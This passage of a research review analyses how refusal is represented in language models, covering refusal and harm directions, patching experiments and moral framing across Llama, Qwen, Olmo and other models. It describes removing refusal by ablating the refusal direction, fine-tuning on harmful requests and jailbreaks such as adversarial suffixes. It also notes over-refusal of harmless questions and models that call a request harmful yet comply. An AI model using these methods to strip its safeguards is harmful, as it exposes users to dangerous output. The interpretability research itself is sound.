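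Only the wording of the refusals differed between the copies, so even how an apology begins can affect how refusal works inside the model. The experiment also shows that a model can learn to refuse harmless questions. But these copies started from a chat model that could already refuse, so training may have reshaped or extended an existing mechanism. Running the same experiment on a base model would be a much better test of whether training can create one.

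### Different training, different directions

The strengthening view also implies that different ways of teaching refusal should all lead to something like the refusal direction already in the base model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, provide evidence on this from three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B). They fine-tuned each in three ways: plain supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about why a request was safe or harmful, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation.

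In all three model families, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. The directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless prompts grew gradually through the layers after training with reasoning, while with the other methods it peaked in the later middle layers and then shrank.

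This result supports the view that alignment training builds a new mechanism, because it covers three model families and the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves rather than comparing finished products from different developers. However, the training data differed between methods. The two supervised methods used 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them from a safety dataset, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts with pairs of better and worse replies, so some of the difference between ORPO and the others may come from the data. The directions also partly overlapped. In Gemma, those from all three methods became more alike again in the middle layers, and the cosine between plain fine-tuning and ORPO was still 0.72 late in the network. Similar training data could explain this, as could something that all three versions inherited from the base model.

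Du and colleagues also tested the base model's refusal direction on post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Ablating the final instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while ablating the base model's direction left them at 95%. The instruct model therefore mostly does not rely on the base direction to refuse. Adding the base direction to harmless prompts made the instruct model refuse only 8% of them, but it made a version with supervised fine-tuning alone refuse 85%. The base direction could still trigger refusals after supervised fine-tuning, even though its cosine similarity with the new direction was very low.

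### What the base direction represents

The main weakness in the Olmo 3 argument is that the base direction may not be a refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson calls it "proto-refusal", but he built it from the stand-in comparison of harmful and harmless requests, so it may only represent that a request is about something dangerous. Zhao and colleagues found that, in chat models, activations at the end of the template track refusal more than harm. The cosine of 0.155 may therefore compare harm in the base model with refusal in the aligned one, and a low value would not be surprising.

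On that reading, the base model could have a separate refusal direction that closely resembles the aligned one but that this method would miss, which would support the strengthening view. It could also have no refusal direction, only a representation of harm that fine-tuning later connected to refusal, which would support the intermediate view. The Olmo 3 trajectory does not show which is correct, because Reblitz-Richardson tracked the direction and not how often the base model refused or what caused it to refuse.

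The same issue helps reconcile his result with that of Arditi and colleagues, who found that harmful and harmless instructions already separated along the chat model's refusal direction in four base models. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations in a base model are 10 units apart. If the line between them has a cosine of 0.155 with the aligned refusal direction, the averages will still be 1.55 units apart along that direction. If the activations within each group vary less than this, the groups will look well separated on a plot. The base model can therefore contain information useful for refusal even if fine-tuning builds most of the direction.

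The Olmo 3 result also calls for caution because the paper is a single-author preprint and its checkpoint trajectory comes from one model with 7 billion parameters. The 0.155 comes from one layer, so it would not reflect a direction that fine-tuning had moved to another layer. However, Reblitz-Richardson preregistered his main tests and has released the base model's direction at each checkpoint, so other researchers can check the trajectory without repeating the whole experiment.

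A better measurement would compute the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests that the Olmo 3 base model declines with equally harmful requests that it answers. If this direction also had a cosine of about 0.15 with the aligned model's, the case that alignment training creates a new direction would be much stronger. Base models in the Olmo family may produce too few refusals for this comparison. An assistant prompt like the one used on Pythia would probably help, provided the model still answered harmless requests.

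## The view that training connects parts that already existed

If the direction in the Olmo 3 base model represents harm, fine-tuning may have left that representation mostly unchanged and given it a new effect on the reply. In the stronger version of this intermediate view, the model could also produce refusals before post-training, which only linked that ability to the representation of harm.

A weaker version of this view requires only that the representation of harm or morality existed before fine-tuning. Reblitz-Richardson's account of Olmo 3 fits this version. He found moral directions that formed in pretraining, a refusal direction whose cosine similarity to its forerunner was only 0.155, and refusals that depend on a harm signal. The weaker version is easy to defend but hard to distinguish, more so than the stronger version, from the view that training builds a new mechanism, since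 any new mechanism for refusing harmful requests also needs some information about the request.

### Harm at the end of the request, refusal at the end of the template

Training can connect harm and refusal only if a chat model represents them separately. Zhao and colleagues have the most direct evidence that it does, from chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They first deleted the template tokens that follow the user's message. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2. The models therefore seem to carry out part of the computation for refusal at those tokens. But they still refused most harmful requests without them, and the deletion leaves a format that was rare in training, which could weaken refusal for unrelated reasons.

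To find out what the activations represent at each position, the researchers averaged them over harmful requests that the model refused and over harmless requests that it answered. They then scored any other activation h by which average it resembled more:

s = cos(h, refused harmful) − cos(h, answered harmless)

A positive score means a request is closer to the harmful requests that were refused. The models' mistakes can show whether the score tracks harm or refusal, because the two coincide in ordinary requests. For example, Llama 3 refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", a harmless question about a trading strategy. This question's score should be negative if the score tracks harm and positive if it tracks refusal.

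At the last token of the request, the score tracked harm, since harmless questions that the models had refused mostly scored negative and harmful requests that they had accepted mostly scored positive. At the last token of the template, both results reversed, so the score tracked refusal, although in Llama 2 only in the later layers.

Shared style may be a confound. The refused harmless questions came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions with alarming words such as "kill" and "strangle", and other XSTest questions were included in the average for answered harmless requests. This could have pulled the refused questions towards that average. However, style cannot explain why the same questions moved to the other side a few tokens later, so the difference between the two positions is better evidence than the result at either one.

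Zhao and colleagues also averaged the scores over all layers, which gave each request one harm score and one refusal score. In Llama 2, the two scores rose together for ordinary requests, but the refused harmless questions had low harm scores, and many of the accepted harmful requests had positive ones. This imperfect correlation could come from a learned link that sometimes fails or from two separate detectors that learned from the same examples, so it does not establish that refusal depends on harm.

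### The reply-inversion task

Steering gives causal evidence, but its effect on ordinary requests doesn't distinguish the two directions, because adding either one makes the model refuse more. Zhao and colleagues therefore also asked the model whether each request could cause harm. On harmless requests, only the harmfulness direction reliably changed the answer to "Certainly", but the "No" that remained under the refusal direction was ambiguous because it could also be a refusal. Harmful requests, for which the correct answer is "Certainly", gave more useful results. In Qwen2, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. This suggests that the harmfulness direction is not just a weaker copy of the refusal direction, since subtracting such a copy should have made a refusal-like "No" less likely.

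This is causal evidence that harm and refusal are represented separately, because the researchers changed the activations while keeping the words of the prompt fixed, and the two interventions had similar effects on one task but different effects on the other. A single internal quantity that represented both harm and refusal could not produce that result. The evidence is limited to a few models of similar size, and Reblitz-Richardson's mixed results with his own version of the task are another reason not to generalise too quickly.

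The separation between the harm and refusal directions may also depend on the layer. Zhao and colleagues report a low cosine similarity on average, but *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions are similar in the middle layers, peaking around layer 12, and less similar in the late layers. A representation of harm could therefore contribute to refusal in the middle layers and still appear unrelated to it in the final ones.

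Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for different kinds of harm in Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, whereas the corresponding refusal direction averaged 0.89. This suggests that several representations of harm lead to one common refusal, as one would expect if training had connected existing representations to a single output. But part of the gap may come from where the researchers measured the directions. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the end of the template vary along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four chat models, and directions in a space with so few dimensions tend to be similar whatever they represent.

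### Removing refusal without removing harm

If refusal depends on a link, it should be possible to break the link without changing the representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the chat models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant replies. The models began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but the harm scores of those requests hardly changed.

Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) have a similar effect. Adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens optimised to elicit an answer, generally lowered the refusal score, while the harm score sometimes stayed high. In some cases, prompts that argued for the request also made the harm score negative.

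The fine-tuning result is the study's best evidence that training can change how a model uses its representation of harm without changing the representation itself. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the refusal representation also stayed much the same. If the activations at the end of the template track whether the model will refuse, they should have changed when it stopped refusing. Perhaps the fine-tuning changed something later in the computation, or the scores are too coarse to show the change.

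Zhao and colleagues tested only chat models, so their results do not show whether the representation of harm existed before fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues' plots of four base models suggest that it did, since harmful and harmless instructions were already well separated. Neither study tracked both the representation and its effect from a base model to its chat version.

### Moral framing in Gemma

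Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz made that comparison for moral verdicts in *Decoded but Unused*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. They used the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, which share an architecture, a tokeniser and a pretraining run.

The researchers wrote a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract account of each of 100 dilemmas from the fictional worlds of *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. In one dilemma, a servant dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. The sympathetic account praises his loyalty, and the condemning one blames the family that used him and left him there. The researchers then asked the model for a verdict and measured the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

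In the instruction-tuned model, this gap was on average 12.18 higher with the sympathetic account than with the condemning one, and it was higher in 83 of the 100 dilemmas. In the pretrained model, the average difference was 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.16. These scores are logarithmic, so a difference of 0.04 raises the odds of "Yes" against "No" by about 4%, while one of 12.18 multiplies them by almost 200,000.

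The pretrained model nevertheless distinguished the two accounts internally. A linear probe could tell from the activations which account the model had read with 92% accuracy, compared with 97% in the tuned model. The difference therefore seems to lie in how the model uses the information. To measure this, Konrad and colleagues computed the cosine between two directions:

ρ = cos(sympathetic − condemning, "Yes" − "No")

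The first is the difference in average activations between the accounts. The second is the difference between the output vectors of the two answers, so a change in activation along it directly favours "Yes". At layer 25, ρ was 0.31 in the tuned model, 8.4 times its value in the pretrained model.

That ratio is imprecise because the pretrained value in its denominator is only 0.04, so a small change in that value would alter the ratio a lot. For comparison, the cosine between random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically differs from zero by about 0.02. The value of 0.31 is well supported, because the cosine in the tuned model never exceeded about 0.05 when the researchers replaced "Yes" and "No" with unrelated pairs such as "cat" and "dog".

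Interventions in the tuned model also showed that the link between framing and verdict is causal. Copying the last token's activation at layer 20 from the run with the condemning framing into the run with the sympathetic one moved the answer 89% of the way to the condemning verdict, and the reverse copy moved it 52% of the way to the sympathetic verdict. Replacing the outputs of ten attention heads (the components that bring in information from earlier tokens) with their averages cut the effect of framing from 12.18 to 5.04, while doing the same to ten random heads left it almost unchanged.

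The researchers have less evidence for their claim that framing has no causal effect in the pretrained model. Rewriting the story intervenes on the input and did not change the verdict, but they report no steering or patching inside that model. They found the same behaviour in nine other instruction-tuned models but did not test the base versions, so the before-and-after comparison covers only one pair of models.

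None of these results are about refusal, because the model was asked only for verdicts on stories and never for help with anything harmful. The study shows that instruction tuning can make an existing representation affect an answer. It doesn't show whether safety training made an existing representation of harm affect refusal, although Konrad and colleagues suggest that their comparison would also work for refusal and compliance.

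### Moral verdicts before instruction tuning

A base model that ignores moral framing when asked a question might still make moral judgements when it continues ordinary text. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) tested seven base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and their instruction-tuned versions. They gave each model pairs of short phrases to complete, such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally" and "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally", and compared the results.

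When the prompt contained only the phrase and the word "is", the models favoured positive words for the better conduct in 94% to 97% of pairs. Every model, including the base models, also gave higher scores to acceptable than to unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS, a public set of moral examples. Base models therefore use moral information in their output, at least when completing a sentence.

Liga and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. For each pair, they ran the model on the worse version, replaced one head's output with its output from the better version, and recorded how much the verdict changed. They compared the ten most important heads in each model on 80 moral pairs and 107 pairs about other standards, such as prudence, manners, taste and good evidence. Five annotators had checked the pairs without knowing the intended categories.

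When the prompt contained "morally", the heads carried the same share of the total effect for both kinds of judgement (a ratio of 1.00, with an interval from 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, their share was slightly smaller for moral pairs (a ratio of 0.90). They are therefore used for evaluation in general. On the ETHICS scenarios, removing them reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads.

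Instruction tuning changed this arrangement little. The distribution of the effect across all heads correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 between the base and tuned versions of each model. In the five smaller pairs, though, the base and tuned models shared only two to five of their ten most important heads. In five of the seven pairs, the heads' raw effects on moral prompts were smaller after tuning.

These results support half of the intermediate view and qualify *Decoded but Unused*. The machinery for moral evaluation clearly exists before instruction tuning, but so does some of its effect on output. The question format may explain why the results differ. Gemma's base model had to read a passage and then answer yes or no, which base models do unreliably. If a model doesn't recognize that it is being asked a question, moral framing won't affect its answer, even if the model represents that framing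 internally. A useful control would ask a factual question about each story, such as whether the servant held the door. If the base model's "Yes" did not depend on the facts either, tuning would have taught it to answer questions in general, including moral ones.

The two studies could also both be right, because Liga and colleagues compared different acts, while Konrad and colleagues compared different accounts of one act, which is a subtler contrast. Neither study establishes how a chat model handles a harmful request. Liga and colleagues gave the tuned models plain text without a chat template, so they measured how the models complete sentences, not how they respond to users.

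### Refusing for lack of knowledge

The stronger version of the intermediate view also requires that a refusal component already existed for training to connect to. Models decline for reasons other than harm, such as not knowing the answer. If both kinds of refusal use the same mechanism, safety training could have reused a general mechanism for declining instead of building a new one.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for such overlap using 213 sets of four matched prompts. One template asks how to find someone's phone number. The model should decline for lack of knowledge if the person is fictional, and for safety if the person is real and the number is private. Each of these two prompts is paired with a similar one that the model should answer. They tested instruct models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma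 2 families, and copies they had trained further on both kinds of refusal.

For each kind, Son and colleagues subtracted the average activation on the answerable prompts from the average on the refused ones. The two resulting directions had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. They also report that each direction has a projection of 0.92 to 0.95 on the line midway between the two, but this follows from the cosine, so it is not further evidence.

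A probe trained to recognise safety refusals was 80% to 86% accurate on knowledge refusals, about as accurate as on safety refusals. But a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. Fictional names may explain much of this difference, because a probe can learn to recognise knowledge refusals by detecting an unfamiliar name, which doesn't help it recognise a refusal to share a real person's private number.

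The two kinds of refusal diverged towards the last layers. The shared direction made words like "sorry" and "regret" more likely and words like "sure" and "certainly" less likely, while the remaining difference separated words about availability from words about law and privacy. Son and colleagues conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies the grounds. The early commitment must still depend on the grounds in some way, since different information has to trigger it for an invented person than for a private number. Two kinds of detection leading to one output would fit the intermediate view well.

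On this view, the "incompetent refusals" of LLaMA 1 and Pythia would be a general way of declining that safety training could later connect to harm.

However, Son and colleagues tested no base models, and all their models had already learned to refuse harmful requests, so knowledge refusals could have used a component that safety training created. Labunets's account of first words could also explain the overlap. If both kinds of refusal begin with "Sorry" or "I", training on either pushes activations in a similar direction, even without a pre-existing component. Running the matched prompts on base models that answer as an assistant would help decide between these explanations. The case for a pre-existing refusal component would be much stronger if those base models already had a direction for not knowing and the chat model's safety refusals used it.

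### Telling the three views apart

The three views make different predictions about a base model that is answering as an assistant but has had no safety training.

| Test in the base model | It already refuses | Training builds a new mechanism | Training connects old parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do activations distinguish harmful from harmless requests? | Yes | Yes or no | Yes |
| Does adding the chat model's refusal direction cause refusals? | Yes | No | Yes |
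| Does copying in the harm component of a harmful request cause refusals? | Yes | No | No |

The top row cannot distinguish between the three views, because all of them allow a positive result. The middle row tests whether the output side existed before safety fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues' steering results suggest that it did, though they lack a comparison with random vectors.

Only the bottom row distinguishes the intermediate view from the claim that base models already refuse. In the closest existing result, Du and colleagues made the Llama 3.1 base model refuse many harmless prompts by adding its own harmful-minus-harmless direction, which counts against the strict form of the intermediate view. But steering can change activations much more than any real request does, and a large change might act through a link that normally has little effect. Interchange patching avoids this problem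 because it changes the activation only by the difference between its values on two real requests.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, studied three base models that refused between 16% and 48% of harmful requests. In each model, they searched one kind of layer for a small set of neurons such that the model would refuse when all the other neurons in those layers were switched off, and comply when only the set was switched off. The sets they found contained less than 1% of the model's parameters. Switching off a set reduced refusals to almost zero, while switching off random neurons had a much smaller effect.

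This suggests that the base models already had some working path from a harmful request to a refusal. However, the search explicitly rewarded compliance from the remaining neurons, so comparing its results with random neurons is too easy a test. A harder test would run the same search for a behaviour that the base model lacks, to see whether the method can assemble a circuit that was not there. Separate searches in the same model also produced sets of neurons that overlapped by only 26%, so none of them can be the only refusal mechanism. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse and repeated the search, starting each time from the previous solution, the overlap between successive checkpoints fell from 98% to 78%. This gradual change is consistent with either strengthening or rewiring.

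Several base models refuse harmful requests far more often than harmless ones, so the claim that base models have no link between harm and refusal is probably false for those models. A more plausible form of the intermediate view is that the link is weak before post-training and strong afterwards, which differs from the strengthening view only in degree. An experimenter could measure the difference by patching the same harm component into a base model and its chat version and comparing how much the odds of refusal change. Both models would need the same plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. Otherwise, the chat model's greater tendency to answer as an assistant would look like a stronger link between harm and refusal.

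## Does moral judgement drive refusal in released chat models?

A chat model that refuses to help with embezzlement will usually also say, if asked, that embezzlement is wrong. This doesn't show that the judgement causes the refusal, because the same words in the request could trigger both replies. The causal question matters for the intermediate view, because training can have connected refusal to moral judgement only if refusal depends on moral judgement after training.

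The most direct tests are Reblitz-Richardson's experiments on stock models, meaning chat models as their developers released them. Refusal in Olmo 3 seems to depend on little moral content beyond harm, while in Llama 3.1 it depends on a good deal more. The question is unresolved for Qwen2.5, and he has not yet run the causal test on GPT-OSS.

### The angle between refusal and judgement

Reblitz-Richardson compared the usual refusal direction with a judgement direction at the template token just before the reply. The judgement direction was the difference between the model's average activations just before it approved of some conduct and those just before it disapproved.

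| Model | Cosine between refusal and judgement | 95th percentile for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |

All three cosines are below the 95th percentile of their nulls, so none is evidence that the two directions are aligned. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the low values in Olmo 3 and Llama as "active separation", but that claim needs a cosine lower than chance would usually produce, and falling below the 95th percentile doesn't show that. If the random cosines roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of random pairs in Olmo 3 would have a cosine of 0.10 or less, ignoring the sign, and about a quarter of those in Llama would have 0.08 or less. These values are ordinary for unrelated directions in such a narrow channel. The value for Qwen is less clear, and Reblitz-Richardson warns that it depends on how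 he rescales the activations.

Activations at the last token vary along few dimensions, which also limits what the angle between any two directions there can show about causes. Most of the model's information about a request is in the activations at the request's own words, which vary along many more dimensions. Attention heads then carry selected information from those words to the last token. Moral content could affect refusal by changing what the heads carry, even if the final refusal and judgement directions are not similar.

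Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, intervened on refusal directions and found that even exactly perpendicular directions can affect each other. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, give an example from three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed a harm direction for each of 11 categories, such as fraud, malware and adult content, and a general harm direction from all the categories together. They then subtracted from each category's direction the part that lay along the general one, leaving a remainder perpendicular to the general harm direction at that layer.

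They then added one of these remainders to the activation at the last token of a harmless request, one layer at a time. In later layers, this usually moved the activations towards general harm, and by more than adding random perpendicular directions did. The largest additions were 60% of the activation's length, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use.

### Swapping moral content between matched requests

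To test causation, Reblitz-Richardson used interchange patching on matched requests, such as the embezzlement request and its honest counterpart. He began with 23 pairs for Olmo 3, then wrote 48 more for a replication. Of the new pairs, 19 passed his screening test, for a pooled total of 42 pairs.

For each pair, he copied activations from one request's run into the other's and measured how far this moved the model along the refusal direction. He then repeated the swap with only part of the activations:

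h_new = h + P(h_twin − h)

Here h is the original activation, h_twin is the activation from the matched request, and P keeps only the part of their difference that lies in a chosen set of directions. If P keeps the whole difference, this is an ordinary full patch. If P keeps only the moral directions, the patch transfers only the matched request's moral content.

The transfer coefficient R(k) compares the two:

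R(k) = (effect of patching k directions) / (effect of the full patch)

R is 1 if the chosen directions reproduce the whole effect and 0 if they reproduce none of it. He calculated R separately for refusal and for moral judgement, which he measured as movement along the judgement direction.

In the original 23 pairs, the full patch moved the refusal measure by −0.0833. Patching only the three-dimensional moral subspace moved it by −0.0282, about a third as much (R = 0.0282 / 0.0833 = 0.34). For judgement, the full patch had an effect of 0.0459 and the moral patch 0.0237, about half as much (R = 0.52). Patching three random directions moved refusal by only −0.0005, so the moral subspace's effect on refusal was not simply the result of patching three directions.

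Much of the moral subspace's effect on refusal came from harm. Patching the harm direction alone moved refusal by −0.0261, almost as much as patching the whole subspace. But when Reblitz-Richardson removed the harm direction from the subspace and patched the rest, refusal still moved by −0.0133, nearly half as much as with the whole subspace. His conclusion that almost all of the subspace's effect is harm is therefore too strong. The 95% interval for the remaining effect excludes zero, though the effect is smaller than 0.0238, the smallest he expected the experiment to detect reliably.

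### Adding more moral directions

Three directions may leave out moral content that refusal depends on, so Reblitz-Richardson also varied the number of directions. He ranked directions by how strongly moral and neutral texts differed along them, then patched the top k, for k = 1, 3, 8 and 16. The top three are not the same three directions as in the example above, so the figures for k = 3 differ slightly from 0.34 and 0.52.

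| Directions patched (k) | R for refusal, 42 pairs (95% interval) | R for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.66 |

The two columns rise together up to three directions, after which refusal levels off near 0.24 while judgement climbs to 0.66. If refusal depended on the same moral content as judgement, it should have kept rising too. The extra directions therefore contain information that affects moral judgement but makes no visible difference to refusal. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in Olmo 3 depends on harm and hardly at all on anything else the model represents about right and wrong.

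This is better evidence than the cosines because it comes from an intervention and the judgement results serve as a positive control. If both columns had stayed low, the patches might have failed to transfer moral content. The levelling-off appeared in both the original and the new pairs, although the 19 new pairs were too few to give a clear result by themselves.

The gap between refusal and judgement is less certain than it looks in the table. Reblitz-Richardson gives an interval for such a difference only when comparing the moral patch with the full patch, as in the worked example. With all 42 pairs, that difference was 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. He had estimated in advance that resolving it would take about 140 pairs. He gives no interval for the larger gap at 16 directions. The refusal interval there lies well below the judgement figure of 0.66, but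 this comparison ignores any uncertainty in the judgement figure.

The two columns also come from different sets of pairs. He measured judgement on a separate set used in all the analyses, so that column stayed the same when he added the new requests. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences between the pairs. Two requests may differ in topic, wording and likely consequences as well as in morality. Moral directions would then carry a smaller share of the difference, however the model decides to refuse. Measuring both outcomes on the same pairs would remove this problem.

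The pooled data also complicate the conclusion that refusal depends on harm. The single harm direction had an R of 0.33 for refusal, so about two thirds of the full effect came from something else. Reblitz-Richardson emphasises that 76% of the effect lies outside the 16 moral directions, but most of it lies outside his harm direction too. Some of the rest may come from more specific information about harm. Park and colleagues found that their category remainders, which contain no general harm at the layer where they computed them, could still make chat models refuse harmless requests. In Gemma and Qwen, the remainder for adult content was the most effective.

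This experiment measured movement along the refusal direction, which may not have changed Olmo 3's replies, since removing that direction at a single layer did not reduce its refusals overall. The judgement direction also affects its replies, but removing it increased refusals, the opposite of what we would expect if disapproval made the model refuse. The experiment therefore supports a limited conclusion about Olmo 3, that harm accounts for much of the effect of moral content on the refusal direction and broader moral content probably adds little.

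### Llama 3.1

When Reblitz-Richardson ran the experiment on Llama 3.1 at layer 16, the changes in refusal had no consistent sign. The patches had worked, because they moved judgement consistently. As he explains in his companion paper on methods, Llama already refused 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so the refusal measure had little room to change.

He then tried earlier layers. Swapping out harmful content consistently reduced the refusal measure at layers 8, 12 and 14, but not at 16. He inferred that the layers before 16 determine whether Llama refuses, and that a patch at layer 16 comes too late. So he repeated the experiment at layer 12 in both Llama and Olmo 3.

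| Model and layer | R for refusal | R for judgement | R for refusal, harm direction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Olmo 3, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | – |
| Llama 3.1, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5, layer 14 | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, moral directions accounted for 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on judgement, so refusal seems to depend on moral content about as broadly as judgement does. Harm alone accounted for 59%. This is the best evidence for a link between moral judgement and refusal in a stock model. Llama also had the lowest cosine of the three models, which illustrates how little the cosines established.

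The moral directions might simply represent harm, so Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of them harm could account for, weighting each moral direction by its contribution to refusal. A single harm direction accounted for 3.6% of the weighted set, and four harm directions built from requests of different severity accounted for 21%. Harm therefore explains little of the result. However, four directions for positive and negative sentiment accounted for 24%, so some of what he calls moral content may be the tone of the text.

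The choice of layer also matters, and he acknowledges that he could have chosen another from the range where the patches worked in Llama. In Olmo 3, moving from layer 16 to layer 12 reduced the gap between judgement and refusal from 0.42 to 0.10. He still counts Olmo 3 at layer 12 as depending on harm, although he calls a slightly larger gap of 0.12 in Qwen unresolved. At layer 12, the two models differ more noticeably in their refusal figures, 0.43 and 0.85.

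In a separate experiment, Reblitz-Richardson asked each model to judge 48 moral scenarios before and after removing its refusal direction from the weights at one layer. The results showed another connection between moral judgement and refusal in Llama.

| Model | Refusal rate before and after | Judgement accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 0.575 → 0.000 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.000 → 0.000 | 0.875 → 0.812 |
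| Llama 3.1 | 0.900 → 0.475 | 0.75 → 0.604 |

Removing the refusal direction lowered Llama's score from 36 correct answers to 29. That is a small drop, but removing random directions of the same size left accuracy nearly unchanged, at about 0.747. Removing the refusal direction at half strength lowered accuracy by 0.083 while the refusal rate was still 90%, so the loss cannot be a side effect of the model refusing less.

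Changing the refusal direction in this ablation affected judgement, but the claim that judgement drives refusal requires an effect the other way. The most likely explanation is that the direction contains moral information that Llama uses for both tasks. That would fit the interchange result, but the ablation alone would give the same result if refusal did not use that information.

### Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS

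Qwen falls between the other two models. Moral directions carried 54% of the effect on refusal (interval 42% to 69%), compared with 38% for harm alone, so refusal in Qwen probably depends on more than a single general harm signal. It is unclear whether refusal depends on moral content as broadly as judgement does, because the gap of 0.12 has an interval from −0.04 to 0.25, which includes zero. Only 19 pairs were suitable for this test. When Reblitz-Richardson resampled them, the pattern he had found in Olmo 3 appeared in 0.6% of samples, and a broad dependence like Llama's appeared in 44%.

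He has not run the interchange experiment on GPT-OSS, so the evidence for that model is correlational. In the reasoning that the model writes before it answers, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with moral content after he removed harm from it. This is consistent with refusal depending on harm, but these cosines have the same limitations as those at the start of this section.

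He also intervened on the reasoning itself by writing its opening. For harmless requests, he inserted an argument that the request would assist a harmful act, and GPT-OSS refused in all seven cases. For harmful requests that it normally refused, he inserted an argument that the request was benign, and GPT-OSS complied in six of ten cases, or five of ten when he repeated the test.

Written arguments can therefore change whether GPT-OSS refuses, but they do not isolate the effect of moral judgement because they also include a conclusion about what to do. One of his examples ends with "the safe action is to decline", which a model could follow without using the assessment that precedes it. A cleaner test would insert only the assessment, such as that the request would injure someone.

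### Does refusal follow the severity of the request?

If moral judgement drives refusal, a model should refuse more often as a request's purpose gets worse. Reblitz-Richardson tested this with requests at five levels of severity, keeping the wording as similar as he could. One series began with setting a monthly budget, moved to keeping cash deposits below a reporting threshold, and ended with laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale.

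Olmo 3 refused about 17% of the requests with the most harmful intent and none of the harmless ones. Llama refused nine of ten harmful requests in a similar test. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that Olmo 3 responds to obvious signs of harm but only slightly to the user's intent. That would explain why it refused between 57.5% and 62% of a different set of harmful requests.

The 17% is probably one refusal in six requests, since the severity test had 30 pairs across five levels. That result is compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from under 1% to about 64%. The rates also did not rise steadily across the levels, at 0%, 17%, 0%, 17% and 17%. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether Olmo 3's refusals follow severity, though it suggests that the model does not refuse nearly everything at the top level.

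*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) adds behavioural evidence from larger models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B on 300 requests, each worded three ways. Each model was asked to rate the harm of a request and predict whether it would refuse, then was sent the same request in a new conversation. The predictions were correct 80% to 95.7% of the time.

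So what a model reports about a request usually agrees with what it does, but the agreement was weaker for difficult cases. The models refused 0.3% of the requests Gondil classed as borderline and 57% of those he classed as likely harmful. Most wrong predictions were in the second group. Sonnet 4, for example, wrongly predicted a refusal 60 times and wrongly predicted an answer three times. Gondil suggests that the models recognise these requests as harmful but refuse only at a higher level of harm than they predict. His study did not change the harm judgement to see whether refusal changed too, so the judgement and the refusal could still depend separately on the same features of the request.

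*SDGO* (2025) finds larger disagreements. Almost all the models it tested were better at identifying harmful requests than at declining them. In the most common mismatch, a model judged a request harmful but then produced harmful content.

Park and colleagues come closer to testing this gap causally. They added their category remainders to harmless requests and measured the answer to "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and the refusal rate. In Qwen2.5, the remainder for hate, harassment and violence raised the share of "could cause harm" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of requests. The remainder for illegal activity raised harm answers by 5.1 points and refusals by 7.1%.

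A model's judgement of harm can therefore change a lot while its refusals barely change. The second half of the contrast is weaker, because it rests on seven refusals against one, with about 100 prompts. Across all 11 categories, the remainders that most affected harm judgements also tended to produce the most refusals, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 in the three models. The researchers also steered different tokens in the two tests. The results fit a real but uneven link between judging harm and refusing. Like Gondil's work and *SDGO*, they concern harm rather than right and wrong more broadly.

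### Blind refusal

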